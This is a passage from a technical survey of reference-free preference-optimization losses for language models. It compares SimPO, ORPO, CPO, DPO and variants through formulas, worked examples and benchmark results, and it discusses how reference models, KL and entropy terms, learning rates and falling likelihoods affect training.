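L_CPO = −log σ(β · S_w − β · S_l) − λ · log π(y_w|x).

The first part of the CPO loss is the DPO loss without its two reference terms. DPO would reduce to it if the reference model gave both answers the same probability. CPO first did well in machine translation, where two versions of a sentence usually have similar lengths, so summing the token log-probabilities without dividing by length probably does little harm there.

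ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) compares odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities:

L_ORPO = −ℓ_w − λ · log σ( log(p_w/(1 − p_w)) − log(p_l/(1 − p_l)) ).

In the example, p_w is 0.22 and p_l is 0.27, so the odds are 0.29 and 0.37 and the difference in log-odds is −0.27. SimPO's gap for the same pair is −0.2, so at these probabilities ORPO's preference part behaves much like SimPO with β = 1.3 and no margin. The two diverge when answers become very predictable, because odds grow without limit as p approaches 1.

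Here λ weights the preference term, and the imitation term has a fixed weight of 1. The imitation term can replace SFT, so ORPO can train a pre-trained model on preference pairs in a single stage.

### What the imitation term gains and costs

SimPO's loss allows the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answer to fall. An imitation term counteracts this by raising the chosen answer's probability. It only partly replaces a reference model, because it pulls the policy towards the answers in the dataset, which may differ from what the starting model would write.

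The imitation term also keeps its strength when the preference loss fades. With β = 10 and γ = 3, SimPO pushes the chosen answer's average up with a force of β · s, which is 9.5 when the two answers' averages are equal and 0.009 when the chosen answer's is 1 nat per token higher. An imitation term averaged over tokens, with a weight of 1, always has a force of 1. It has little influence at first, but on pairs the policy has separated by 1 nat per token, it is about a hundred times as strong as the preference loss, and training turns into SFT on the chosen answers.

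Meng and colleagues used these values of β and γ when they tested the imitation term on Llama-3-8B Instruct. Adding the term cut SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4% but raised its score on GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1%. The starting model had scored 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 68.7% on GSM8K, so the mixture kept a little over half of SimPO's gain in chat and recovered about two thirds of its loss in arithmetic. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, dropped from 63.9% to 60.5%.

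Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, found a similar drawback in chat when they separated ORPO's components. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback alone, using its chosen answers for SFT and its pairs for preference training.

| Starting model | Preference training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
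|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | ORPO with imitation term | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| After SFT | ORPO with imitation term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| After SFT | ORPO without imitation term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO's single stage saves a training run, but ORPO scored 9.3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 than SFT followed by the preference part of its loss alone. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the imitation term is redundant because −log p_w already appears when the odds-ratio loss is expanded. That argument is incomplete because another term in the expansion offsets −log p_w, and the loss can still fall while the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall. The measured difference is better evidence, though it covers only chat benchmarks, where the imitation term also did badly in the SimPO test.

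In Meng and colleagues' results, losses with an imitation term mostly preserved arithmetic better than those without one. In the same Llama-3-8B Instruct setting, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, which all have the term, kept GSM8K scores between 66.7% and 68.2%, close to the starting model's 68.7%, while DPO fell to 54.5%. But the term was not always enough. RRHF also has one, yet it fell to 58.7% in this setting and from 28.1% to 4.8% on Mistral-7B Base. Nor was the term always necessary, since KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, kept 66.4% on Llama-3-8B Instruct with a reference model and no imitation term.

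### Later changes to SimPO

AlphaPO changes the shape of SimPO's reward. Gupta and colleagues replace the logarithm with

r_α(x, y) = β · (1 − p^(−α))/α.

As α approaches 0, this becomes SimPO's reward, β · log p. With α = −1 it is β · (p − 1), which is linear in p, and with α = 1 it is β · (1 − 1/p).

The shape determines how much a given gap counts at different probabilities. For example, two pairs can each have a gap of 0.8 nats per token, with chosen and rejected averages of −0.5 and −1.3 in one pair, and −2.5 and −3.3 in the other. With β = 2, their reward differences are as follows.

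| Reward | Averages −0.5 and −1.3 | Averages −2.5 and −3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| α = −1 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| SimPO (α → 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| α = 1 | 4.0 | 29.9 |

With α = −1, keeping the chosen answer probable helps lower the loss, while with α = 1, the policy can increase the reward difference by making both answers less probable. But a large difference brings the loss close to zero, so training on the pair soon stops. Gupta and colleagues show that, because of these opposing effects, the size of the gradient does not simply rise or fall with α.

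The AlphaPO paper reports relative gains over SimPO of 7% to 10% on AlpacaEval 2 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. A 10% gain on SimPO's 32.1% for Mistral-7B, for example, would be about 3 points. The two methods were roughly level on Gemma-2-9B. AlphaPO also adds a setting to tune, besides β, γ and the learning rate.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested AlphaPO's reward, without a margin, on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. It averaged 29.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 28.9% for SimPO and 30.2% for DPO. Its lead over SimPO is only slightly larger than the variation between random seeds.

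SimPER goes in the opposite direction and removes every setting from the loss:

L_SimPER = p_l − p_w.

In the example, the loss is 0.27 − 0.22 = 0.05. SimPER's score is the same as AlphaPO's with α = −1, apart from the scale, but its loss is the plain difference between the two scores, with no σ and no margin. Training pushes each answer's average log-probability in proportion to the answer's own p. When the typical token probability of a rejected answer has fallen to 1%, the downward push is only 0.01, which limits how far training drives such answers down. But a good answer with a very low probability under the policy also gets almost no push. The user still has to choose a learning rate.

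Other variants replace the constant γ with a margin for each pair. The margin could, for example, be small when a scoring model rates the two answers almost equally and large when it rates them far apart. AlphaDPO, which is unrelated to AlphaPO despite the similar name, adjusts the margin according to the log-ratio between the policy and a reference model. This restores some of DPO's pair-by-pair adjustment but brings back the reference model that SimPO removed.

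ConfPO applies the preference loss only to tokens that the policy gives a low probability. Many other tokens, such as the second half of a long word, follow almost automatically from the preceding text and reveal little about why one answer is better. If an answer's tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, SimPO averages all four log-probabilities and gets −0.64. A loss restricted to the unlikely token uses −2.3. The selection needs no extra model because the policy has already computed the probabilities. But a low probability can also indicate a typo or an odd word choice, so the selected tokens aren't always the ones that matter.

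### The original comparison at 7 to 9 billion parameters

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other losses on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For the Base settings, they ran SFT on UltraChat, a public set of about 200,000 dialogues. They tried four learning rates for every loss and, for most losses, several values of the loss's own hyperparameters, then reported the best result. They started ORPO from the SFT model, like the other losses, because this worked better than starting from the pre-trained model.

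The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for SimPO, DPO and the four losses with an imitation term. It also includes R-DPO, a version of DPO that corrects for length. "New labels" again means labels from ArmoRM.

| Loss | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Instruct, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
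| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | – | 31.3 | 37.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | – | 26.9 | 33.9 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | – | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 | 38.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 | 48.2 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 | 53.7 |

Dashes mark results for which the paper gives two conflicting figures. SimPO scores highest in every column, and in the first four it leads the next-best loss by 3.6 to 4.8 points. Dropping the reference model can't fully explain SimPO's scores, because the four losses with an imitation term also drop it and score below DPO wherever their figures don't conflict.

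SimPO's lead is less uniform on Arena-Hard. On Llama-3-8B Base it beat DPO by 23.4% to 15.9%, but on the Instruct version only by 33.8% to 32.6%. CPO beat SimPO on Mistral-7B Instruct by 22.6% to 21.0%, but its answers were about 50% longer. Arena-Hard as used here has no length correction, so the extra length may have helped CPO.

Meng and colleagues conclude from their results with the new labels that a strong starting model and better preference data reduce the differences between losses. Their raw win rates support this for SimPO and DPO, which were 2.6 points apart with the old labels and both reached 47.5% with the new ones. But the length-controlled gaps widened, with SimPO's lead growing from 4.4 to 5.5 points over DPO and from 17.8 to 19.8 over SLiC-HF. The two measures differ because SimPO's answers were 11% shorter than DPO's with the new labels, and the length correction favors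 shorter answers.

The team later trained Gemma-2-9B on its own answers, again with ArmoRM's labels. The length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 67.8% with DPO and to 72.4% with SimPO. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 58.9% and SimPO 59.1%, while two other SimPO runs with different learning rates both scored 58.3%. In September 2024, the SimPO model ranked 25th in Chatbot Arena's human voting, compared with 36th for the original Gemma. Meng and colleagues report no Chatbot Arena result for their DPO model, so the ranking shows only an improvement over the original Gemma.

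### Independent rankings

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran a more even comparison, using about 651 GPU-days for all their experiments. Their main test uses Llama-3.1-8B but otherwise resembles the Llama-3-8B Base setting, with SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback. They removed ORPO's imitation term and added a scaling factor β to its log-odds so that it could be tuned like the other losses. Kimi K2.5 scored the answers to MT-Bench's 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

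| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 26.8 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.2 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.7 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO, modified | pairwise | 28.3 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.2 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.2 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.2 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
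| ASFT | pointwise | 20.8 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately, even when the difference is already large. The four pairwise losses did better than the four pointwise ones on all three benchmarks. Of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four, this split gave the largest advantage on each one. Using a reference model made no consistent difference to a loss's best score.

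Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. If a model gives both answers to a prompt unusually high scores, a pairwise loss is unaffected, but a pointwise loss also pushes the model to correct the overall level. In a toy experiment with small neural networks, pairwise losses did better only when the data contained such prompt-specific shifts and the network was mid-sized. The smallest networks ranked answers about equally well with either loss, and the largest could both correct the level and rank the answers.

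SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is only 0.8 points here, compared with 3.8 in the original Llama-3-8B Base setting. One likely reason is DPO's tuning. The original search went no lower than β = 0.01, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found the best values were 0.003 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.005 for Mistral-7B. The original comparison may therefore have understated DPO's performance, although the two studies also differ in Llama version and SFT settings. ORPO rose much more, from 12.2% to 28.3%, which is consistent with the damage its imitation term did in the earlier test.

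The new comparison was not entirely fair to SimPO either. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search tried seven values of β but only one learning rate and one target gap for SimPO, compared with six values of β and three learning rates for DPO. On Mistral-7B, where SimPO's search was wider, IPO led on AlpacaEval 2 with a length-corrected win rate of 24.5%, and SimPO scored 23.1%. SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score, 22.3%, compared with 15.9% for IPO. On both models, SimPO beat IPO on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate but lost after length correction, which suggests that longer answers explain part of its Arena-Hard lead.

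On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the pairwise losses scored between 10.6% (SimPO) and 11.4% (DPO) on AlpacaEval 2, and the pointwise losses scored nearly the same. The amount of SFT data mattered more on Llama-3.1-8B. All methods reached at least 95% of their full score with about a tenth of UltraChat, but with only 1% to 5% of it, DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, did better than SimPO and ORPO.

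SimPO compares less favourably on mathematics. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of mathematical solutions, its GSM8K score rose from 66.8% after SFT to 78.9% with SimPO and 83.0% with both DPO and the modified ORPO. SimPO's best β was 20, the largest value they tried, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap. SimPO's gain also shows that preference training without an imitation term can improve arithmetic when the pairs are about mathematics. Arithmetic usually got worse in the tests by Meng and colleagues, which used pairs from UltraFeedback's general prompts.

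Two other groups reported less success with SimPO on broader sets of tests. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) describes a "seesaw" in which the SimPO model released by Meng and colleagues had the best AlpacaEval 2 score but lost a good deal on other benchmarks. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly released training recipe, compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from an early version of its own model. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model overall, and the team used it for the final models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Length-normalised DPO averages over tokens, as SimPO does, but keeps the reference model.

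## What a reference model does, and what replaces it in SimPO

A reference model discourages the policy's probabilities from drifting away from those of the starting model, and it gives each preference pair its own margin. SimPO removes this penalty on drift and uses the same margin, γ, for every pair.

The pull toward the reference model is strongest in reinforcement learning. The KL penalty applies to the answers the policy currently writes and grows as the policy drifts, so beyond some distance the added penalty outweighs any further gain in reward. The pull is weaker in DPO, because on a correctly labelled pair the loss keeps pushing the two answers apart, but less hard as the gap in their log-probabilities widens. With β = 0.1, a pair's weight in the gradient starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once training has widened the gap by 30 nats.

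*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) shows that in an idealised case with only two possible answers, DPO's gap grows forever, though only logarithmically with training time. IPO penalises the squared distance from a target gap, so it reduces the gap when it overshoots. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on correct and incorrect mathematical solutions, DPO's gap reached 1,540 nats after 2,000 steps, while IPO's stayed near its target of 5. Including a reference model in the loss therefore does not guarantee that the policy stays close to that model.

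### A margin for each pair

DPO's margin for a pair, γ_ref, is β times the reference model's gap, meaning its log-probability for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one. With this margin, every pair needs the same improvement in its gap, wherever it began, whereas SimPO's constant γ requires every pair to reach the same final gap per token. Suppose the reference model's log-probabilities are −20 for the chosen answer and −15 for the rejected one in pair A, and the reverse in pair B. With β = 0.1, γ_ref is −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the expression inside σ in DPO's loss starts at zero for both pairs, and increasing either pair's gap by 10 nats raises it to 1. Under SimPO, if all four answers have 20 tokens and the target gap is 0.5 nats per token, pair A has to gain 0.75 nats per token and pair B only 0.25.

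In practice, γ_ref is negative more often than not. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) found that a Mistral-7B model after SFT gave the chosen answer the higher probability in only 43.5% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs. Length probably explains part of this, since longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities. SimPO's γ, by contrast, is positive for every pair.

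Çağatan and Akgün nevertheless see γ as a reasonable substitute for the reference model's margins. They tracked the reference model's log-probability difference while training Pythia 1B with DPO and found that it stayed within a fairly narrow range. But they plotted batch averages, which vary much less than single pairs. Averaging 64 independent pairs, for example, divides the standard deviation by eight. They also suggest that a reference model sets smaller margins for easy pairs and larger ones for hard pairs. The formula does the opposite if an easy pair is one that the reference model already ranks correctly, like pair B.

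### The maximum-entropy derivation

DPO follows from the RLHF objective with its KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün looked for a similar origin for SimPO and found it in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises

E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π).

The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's answers. It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The coefficient α sets the weight of the entropy.

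To solve the problem for one prompt, define

π_r(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(r(x, y)/α) over all possible answers. The objective then equals α · log Z(x) − α · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π_r itself. Rafailov and colleagues solve the KL-penalised objective by the same steps, with the reference model's probability as an extra factor. Taking logarithms gives

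r(x, y) = α · log π_r(y|x) + α · log Z(x).

For example, if three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and α is 1, Z is 11.1 and the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The log-probabilities of the first two answers differ by 1, exactly like their rewards. As in DPO, the term with Z cancels within a pair, which leaves a loss without a reference model:

L = −log σ(α · log π(y_w|x) − α · log π(y_l|x)).

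Liu and colleagues had already proved this equivalence, as Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge.

Maximum-entropy training has a hidden reference model, the uniform distribution, which treats every string of tokens as equally likely. Up to a constant, entropy is the negative of the KL divergence from this distribution, so the objective is the same as RLHF's, except that it pulls the model towards random text instead of the SFT model.

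SimPO adds length normalisation and the margin γ to the loss above. Neither follows from the derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün say that both are practical additions. Dividing α by each answer's length in the objective doesn't produce SimPO exactly, because the solution then contains an extra term, α/|y|, that cancels only if the two answers are equally long. With α = 2 and answers of 20 and 40 tokens, this term changes the reward difference by 0.05. Çağatan and Akgün also carry over DPO's guarantee that for any set of rewards, some policy can represent them up to a constant for each prompt, but their proof covers only the loss without normalisation or margin.

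The additions matter in practice. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with the bare loss and with DPO, using the best β for each. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.6% to 12.8% with the bare loss and to 16.3% with DPO, and the bare loss produced answers about twice as long. This was partly because the bare loss gave the token that ends an answer more extreme probabilities, while DPO taught the model to distinguish better between chosen and rejected answers at that token.

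The best β for the bare loss was 100. Liu and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy helps to prevent degenerate text. A simpler possibility is that a high β limits how much training distorts the policy. At β = 100, a pair's weight falls below 0.01 once the chosen answer leads by 0.05 nats, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have almost no effect on training.

### Entropy against a KL penalty in online training

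If SimPO is an offline relative of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an entropy bonus might also replace the KL penalty when the policy learns from its own answers. Çağatan and Akgün tested this with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. They trained the models with RLOO for about one pass through the data, limited summaries to 53 tokens, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

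The runs differed in how they adjusted the reward model's score r_φ. The KL runs used

r_φ(x, y) − β · (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)), with β = 0.05,

and the entropy runs used

r_φ(x, y) − (β/|y|) · log π(y|x), with six values of β from 0.01 to 0.5.

They divided the entropy term by length because a policy could otherwise collect a larger bonus just by writing more.

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus respond differently to drift, as the table shows for an invented 40-token summary. The calculations use β = 0.05 for the penalty and 0.1 for the bonus.

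| Summary | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference model | KL penalty | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −40 | −40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Policy has become more certain of it | −20 | −40 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Odd text that the policy has begun to write | −60 | −120 | 3.00 | 0.15 |

The KL penalty penalizes both kinds of drift. The entropy bonus penalizes growing certainty but raises the reward for odd text, because the policy assigns that text low probability. If the reward model also scores such text highly, nothing in the adjusted reward penalizes it.

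The results of the training runs were as follows.

| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁷ | Entropy bonus, 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | stable | over-optimised | stable | – |
| Pythia 2.8B | stable | over-optimised | over-optimised | over-optimised |
| Pythia 6.9B | stable | over-optimised | stable | – |

At 2.8 billion parameters, all six entropy coefficients failed at both of the lower learning rates, and no run beat the SFT model. At 1 billion parameters, the runs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ improved on the SFT model, but so did a run with an entropy coefficient of zero. The low learning rate kept training stable there, and the entropy bonus had no visible effect. The bonus shrank during stable runs and grew during over-optimised ones.

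Çağatan and Akgün also measured how far the policy had moved from the SFT model. With a well-chosen coefficient, the KL-penalised runs moved quickly at first and then slowly. In the entropy runs at 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, the divergence grew roughly linearly without an immediate collapse, but similar distances at 2.8 billion coincided with severe over-optimisation. A distance that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another, and the entropy bonus contains no information about where that limit is.

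Large individual updates did not explain the failures. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Çağatan and Akgün tightened the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001, which should have kept each update tiny, but the policy still drifted faster and faster until it over-optimised.

### What the sign-flip test adds

The comparison doesn't show whether the entropy bonus did harm or just failed to help. The KL penalty applies to an answer's total log-probability, while the bonus applies to its average per token. For a 50-token summary, even the largest entropy coefficient amounts to 0.01 per nat of the total, a fifth of the KL coefficient. Most of the entropy runs were therefore close to training with no restraint.

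To separate the two explanations, Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the entropy term, so that the policy was rewarded for text to which it assigned high probability. At 1 billion parameters this prevented over-optimisation even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suggests that the entropy bonus itself caused some of the over-optimisation in the 1-billion-parameter runs that used it. With β = 0.05, the win rate was competitive with that of the KL-penalised run. A β of 0.01 constrained the policy too little, and values of 0.2 or more stalled learning.

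At 2.8 billion parameters, the reversed term also failed. Coefficients below 0.05 stopped the reward from improving, and coefficients of 0.1 or more led to over-optimisation. This is strange because a stronger pull towards probable text should restrain the policy more, as it did at 1 billion. Either the term works differently in the larger model or chance played a large part.

Each configuration ran with a single random seed, so chance is a serious possible explanation for the results. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was less stable than both the smaller and the larger one, but Çağatan and Akgün say they can't treat this as a real effect of size with only one seed. They also describe their explanation of the failures as correlational and limit it to Pythia models on TL;DR. They tried to add a second dataset, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, but could not reproduce the DPO baselines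 on it. The most solid result is at 2.8 billion parameters, where the entropy runs failed at every coefficient while the KL penalty worked at a learning rate ten to twenty times as high.

None of these online runs used the SimPO loss. They show that an entropy bonus is a poor replacement for a KL penalty when a policy can exploit weaknesses in a reward model. SimPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so its policy can't do this.

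### What restrains SimPO offline

Meng and colleagues measured SimPO's drift by computing the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model on the chosen answers of held-out pairs, for Mistral-7B Base. They found it reasonably small, even though the loss doesn't include the reference model. They credit a low learning rate, preference data that cover many subjects, and large models' general ability to learn new things without losing old ones. The last two may help small models less.

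A larger β reduced the divergence with both losses, but more sharply with DPO. With SimPO, the divergence probably fell because the pairs' weights shrink sooner at a larger β.

Meng and colleagues averaged the KL divergence over answers from the dataset, whereas a true KL divergence averages over answers that the policy generates. A policy that moves probability to text outside the dataset could therefore look close to the reference model on their measure. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's text degenerates.

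Çağatan and Akgün came close to that outcome with offline SimPO on Pythia 1B. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO, SimPO over-optimised at all five margins from 0 to 2. The answers' log-probabilities fell to an extreme degree, and larger margins made this worse. SimPO did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. They conclude that a low learning rate can serve as the anchor SimPO otherwise lacks. A low rate isn't the whole explanation, since one of Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-8B runs used a higher rate for SimPO than for DPO. It also works differently from a KL penalty. It limits how far the policy can move in a given number of steps, whether the change is good or bad, so it gives less protection in a longer run.

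### The case that a frozen reference holds a model back

Preference training is supposed to improve the starting model, so tying the policy to that model may limit the improvement. Meng and colleagues suspect this is why smaller values of β worked better on Mistral-7B Base, a weak starting model, even though the policy diverged further from it.

Liu and colleagues tested DPO over a wider range. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen answer the higher probability, both as percentages.

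| β | Mistral-7B, win rate | Mistral-7B, pairs ranked correctly | Tulu-2-7B, win rate | Tulu-2-7B, pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.6 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5 | 9.4 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3 | 10.0 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4 | 10.5 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5 | 7.9 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4 | degenerate text | 68.0 |

Loosening the tie to the reference model helped both models up to a point, but loosening it slightly further did damage. The models kept ranking more pairs correctly even after their text had begun to get worse. Liu and colleagues traced the damage to a small group of tokens whose probabilities changed enormously, especially the token that ends an answer, which became much less likely. A penalty on whole answers does little to prevent such changes in single tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters showed a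 similar trend as β varied.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the reference model with a stronger one. Mistral-7B reached 20.3% with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, compared with 16.3% when the reference was its own starting model. The instruct model itself scores 20.6%. The best β rose from 0.01 to 1, so holding the policy closer to the reference helped when the reference was better. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is stronger still, gave only 15.4%. Tulu-2-7B showed the reverse, gaining slightly from the Llama model and not at all from the Mistral one. Liu and colleagues suspect that a reference model has to resemble the policy, for instance by sharing its base model or family. These results show that a reference model can guide the policy as well as restrain it, which a constant margin cannot do.

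### Does the reference model go stale?

Xu and colleagues describe another way a frozen reference might hurt training, which they call staleness. As the policy moves away from the reference model, DPO's log-ratios grow, the pairs' weights shrink and learning slows. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which a static reference model keeps training stable but may limit how far the policy adapts, and reviews methods that update the reference during training.

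To test the idea, Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on pairs of its own mathematical solutions, varying how often they replaced the reference model with a copy of the current policy. The best accuracy was 50% with a frozen reference, 68% when it was replaced every 2,000 steps, 73% when it was replaced every 200 steps, and 75% with SimPO.

Xu and colleagues' mathematics supports the word "staleness" less than this result suggests. A frozen reference adds a constant, γ_ref, to each pair's loss, and a constant cannot become out of date. They note in their appendix that it shifts the starting point of the curve without changing its shape. SimPO's weights also shrink as the gap grows, but on a different scale. Suppose the policy begins with equal log-probabilities for two 200-token answers, then comes to favor the preferred answer by 50 nats, or 0.25 per token.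 The pair's weight is then 0.007 under DPO with β = 0.1, but 0.62 under SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1. A smaller β would keep DPO's weights from shrinking so early, with no need to refresh the reference.

The accuracy measure also suits SimPO. Xu and colleagues define it as the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the correct solution the higher log-probability. SimPO trains log-probabilities directly, apart from dividing them by length, whereas DPO trains their change since the start. In Liu and colleagues' table, lowering β raised the share of pairs that Mistral-7B ranked correctly from 49.5% to 70.4% with the reference model frozen throughout, a gain similar in size to the one from refreshing it. The models and data differ, so this doesn't prove that the two remedies are the same. The model that reached 70.4% also wrote worse answers than the one that reached 60.5%, so the gain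 from refreshing may not carry over to writing.

The difference was much smaller on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. After training on UltraFeedback, SimPO beat DPO by 0.3 to 2.0 points on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, averaged over five seeds. The DPO runs used β = 0.1, which was too large in both of Liu and colleagues' tests.

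Xu and colleagues also report that divergence from the starting model grew 214-fold during training with SimPO and 2.6-fold with DPO. They describe this as SimPO diverging 82 times more, but 82 is the ratio of the growth factors, not of the final divergences. On GSM8K the factors were 24 for SimPO and 1.3 for DPO. SimPO's faster growth is consistent with the idea that a reference model slows drift, but Meng and colleagues found small divergences, which suggests that SimPO's drift depends heavily on the training settings. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with LoRA, which usually needs higher rates than full training.

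Their remedy adds label smoothing to SimPO, still without a reference model. Label smoothing treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.05, the loss begins to narrow a pair's gap once β · gap − γ exceeds log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. At β = 2 and γ = 1, this limits the gap to about 2 nats per token, which is plausible. But Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1, which raises the limit to nearly 30 nats per token, far beyond any realistic gap. Training with the smoothed loss gave IFEval scores 0.3 to 2.6 points higher than SimPO, but such a high limit can hardly explain the improvement.

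### Weighing the two cases

The evidence for pulling the policy back toward the reference model comes mainly from online training, and the evidence against a strong pull comes mainly from offline training. These findings are compatible because the pressure to drift differs between the two settings. In online training, the policy keeps producing new text that the reward model can score incorrectly, so the pressure lasts as long as training does. In offline training, the preference pairs are fixed and their weights shrink during training, and a single pass at a low learning rate often ends before the policy has moved far from its starting point.

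Offline training still needs some limit on how far the model moves from its starting point. Halving β from 0.01 to 0.005 undid part of DPO's gain on Mistral-7B and ruined Tulu-2-7B, and a fivefold increase in the learning rate did similar harm to SimPO on Pythia 1B. Without a reference model, the limit therefore depends on the learning rate instead of β, and a bad setting is just as harmful.

The two arguments conflict for small language models. These models start out weak, so by Meng and colleagues' reasoning they have more to gain from moving away from their starting point, but the Pythia 1B runs suggest that they also over-optimise easily. A fair comparison at this size has to include learning rates well below 10⁻⁶ for SimPO and β values well below 0.1 for DPO. If it tests only the usual defaults, one method may do better only because its settings were better chosen.

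## Forgetting, falling likelihoods and variation between runs

Offline SimPO training can damage a model even while the loss, reward gap and reward accuracy all improve. None of these metrics measures how likely the model still is to produce the preferred answer, whether it can still do arithmetic, or what it writes on its own.

### How both answers become less likely

The SimPO loss depends on the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, not on their level. Suppose both answers in a pair start at −1.0 nats per token, with β = 2 and γ = 1. Training could end in either of these ways.

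| | Chosen average | Rejected average | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Outcome A | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Outcome B | −2.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The loss is the same in outcomes A and B. The typical probability of a chosen token starts at 37% and rises to 45% in outcome A, but falls to 14% in outcome B, which makes a chosen answer of 100 tokens e^100 times less likely than it was at the start.

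During preference training, the mean log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the effect also appears on held-out pairs with DPO.

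The cause lies in how the two answers' gradients overlap, as Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, showed. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two average log-probabilities. One small SimPO step changes the averages by about

chosen: C · (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

rejected: C · (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²),

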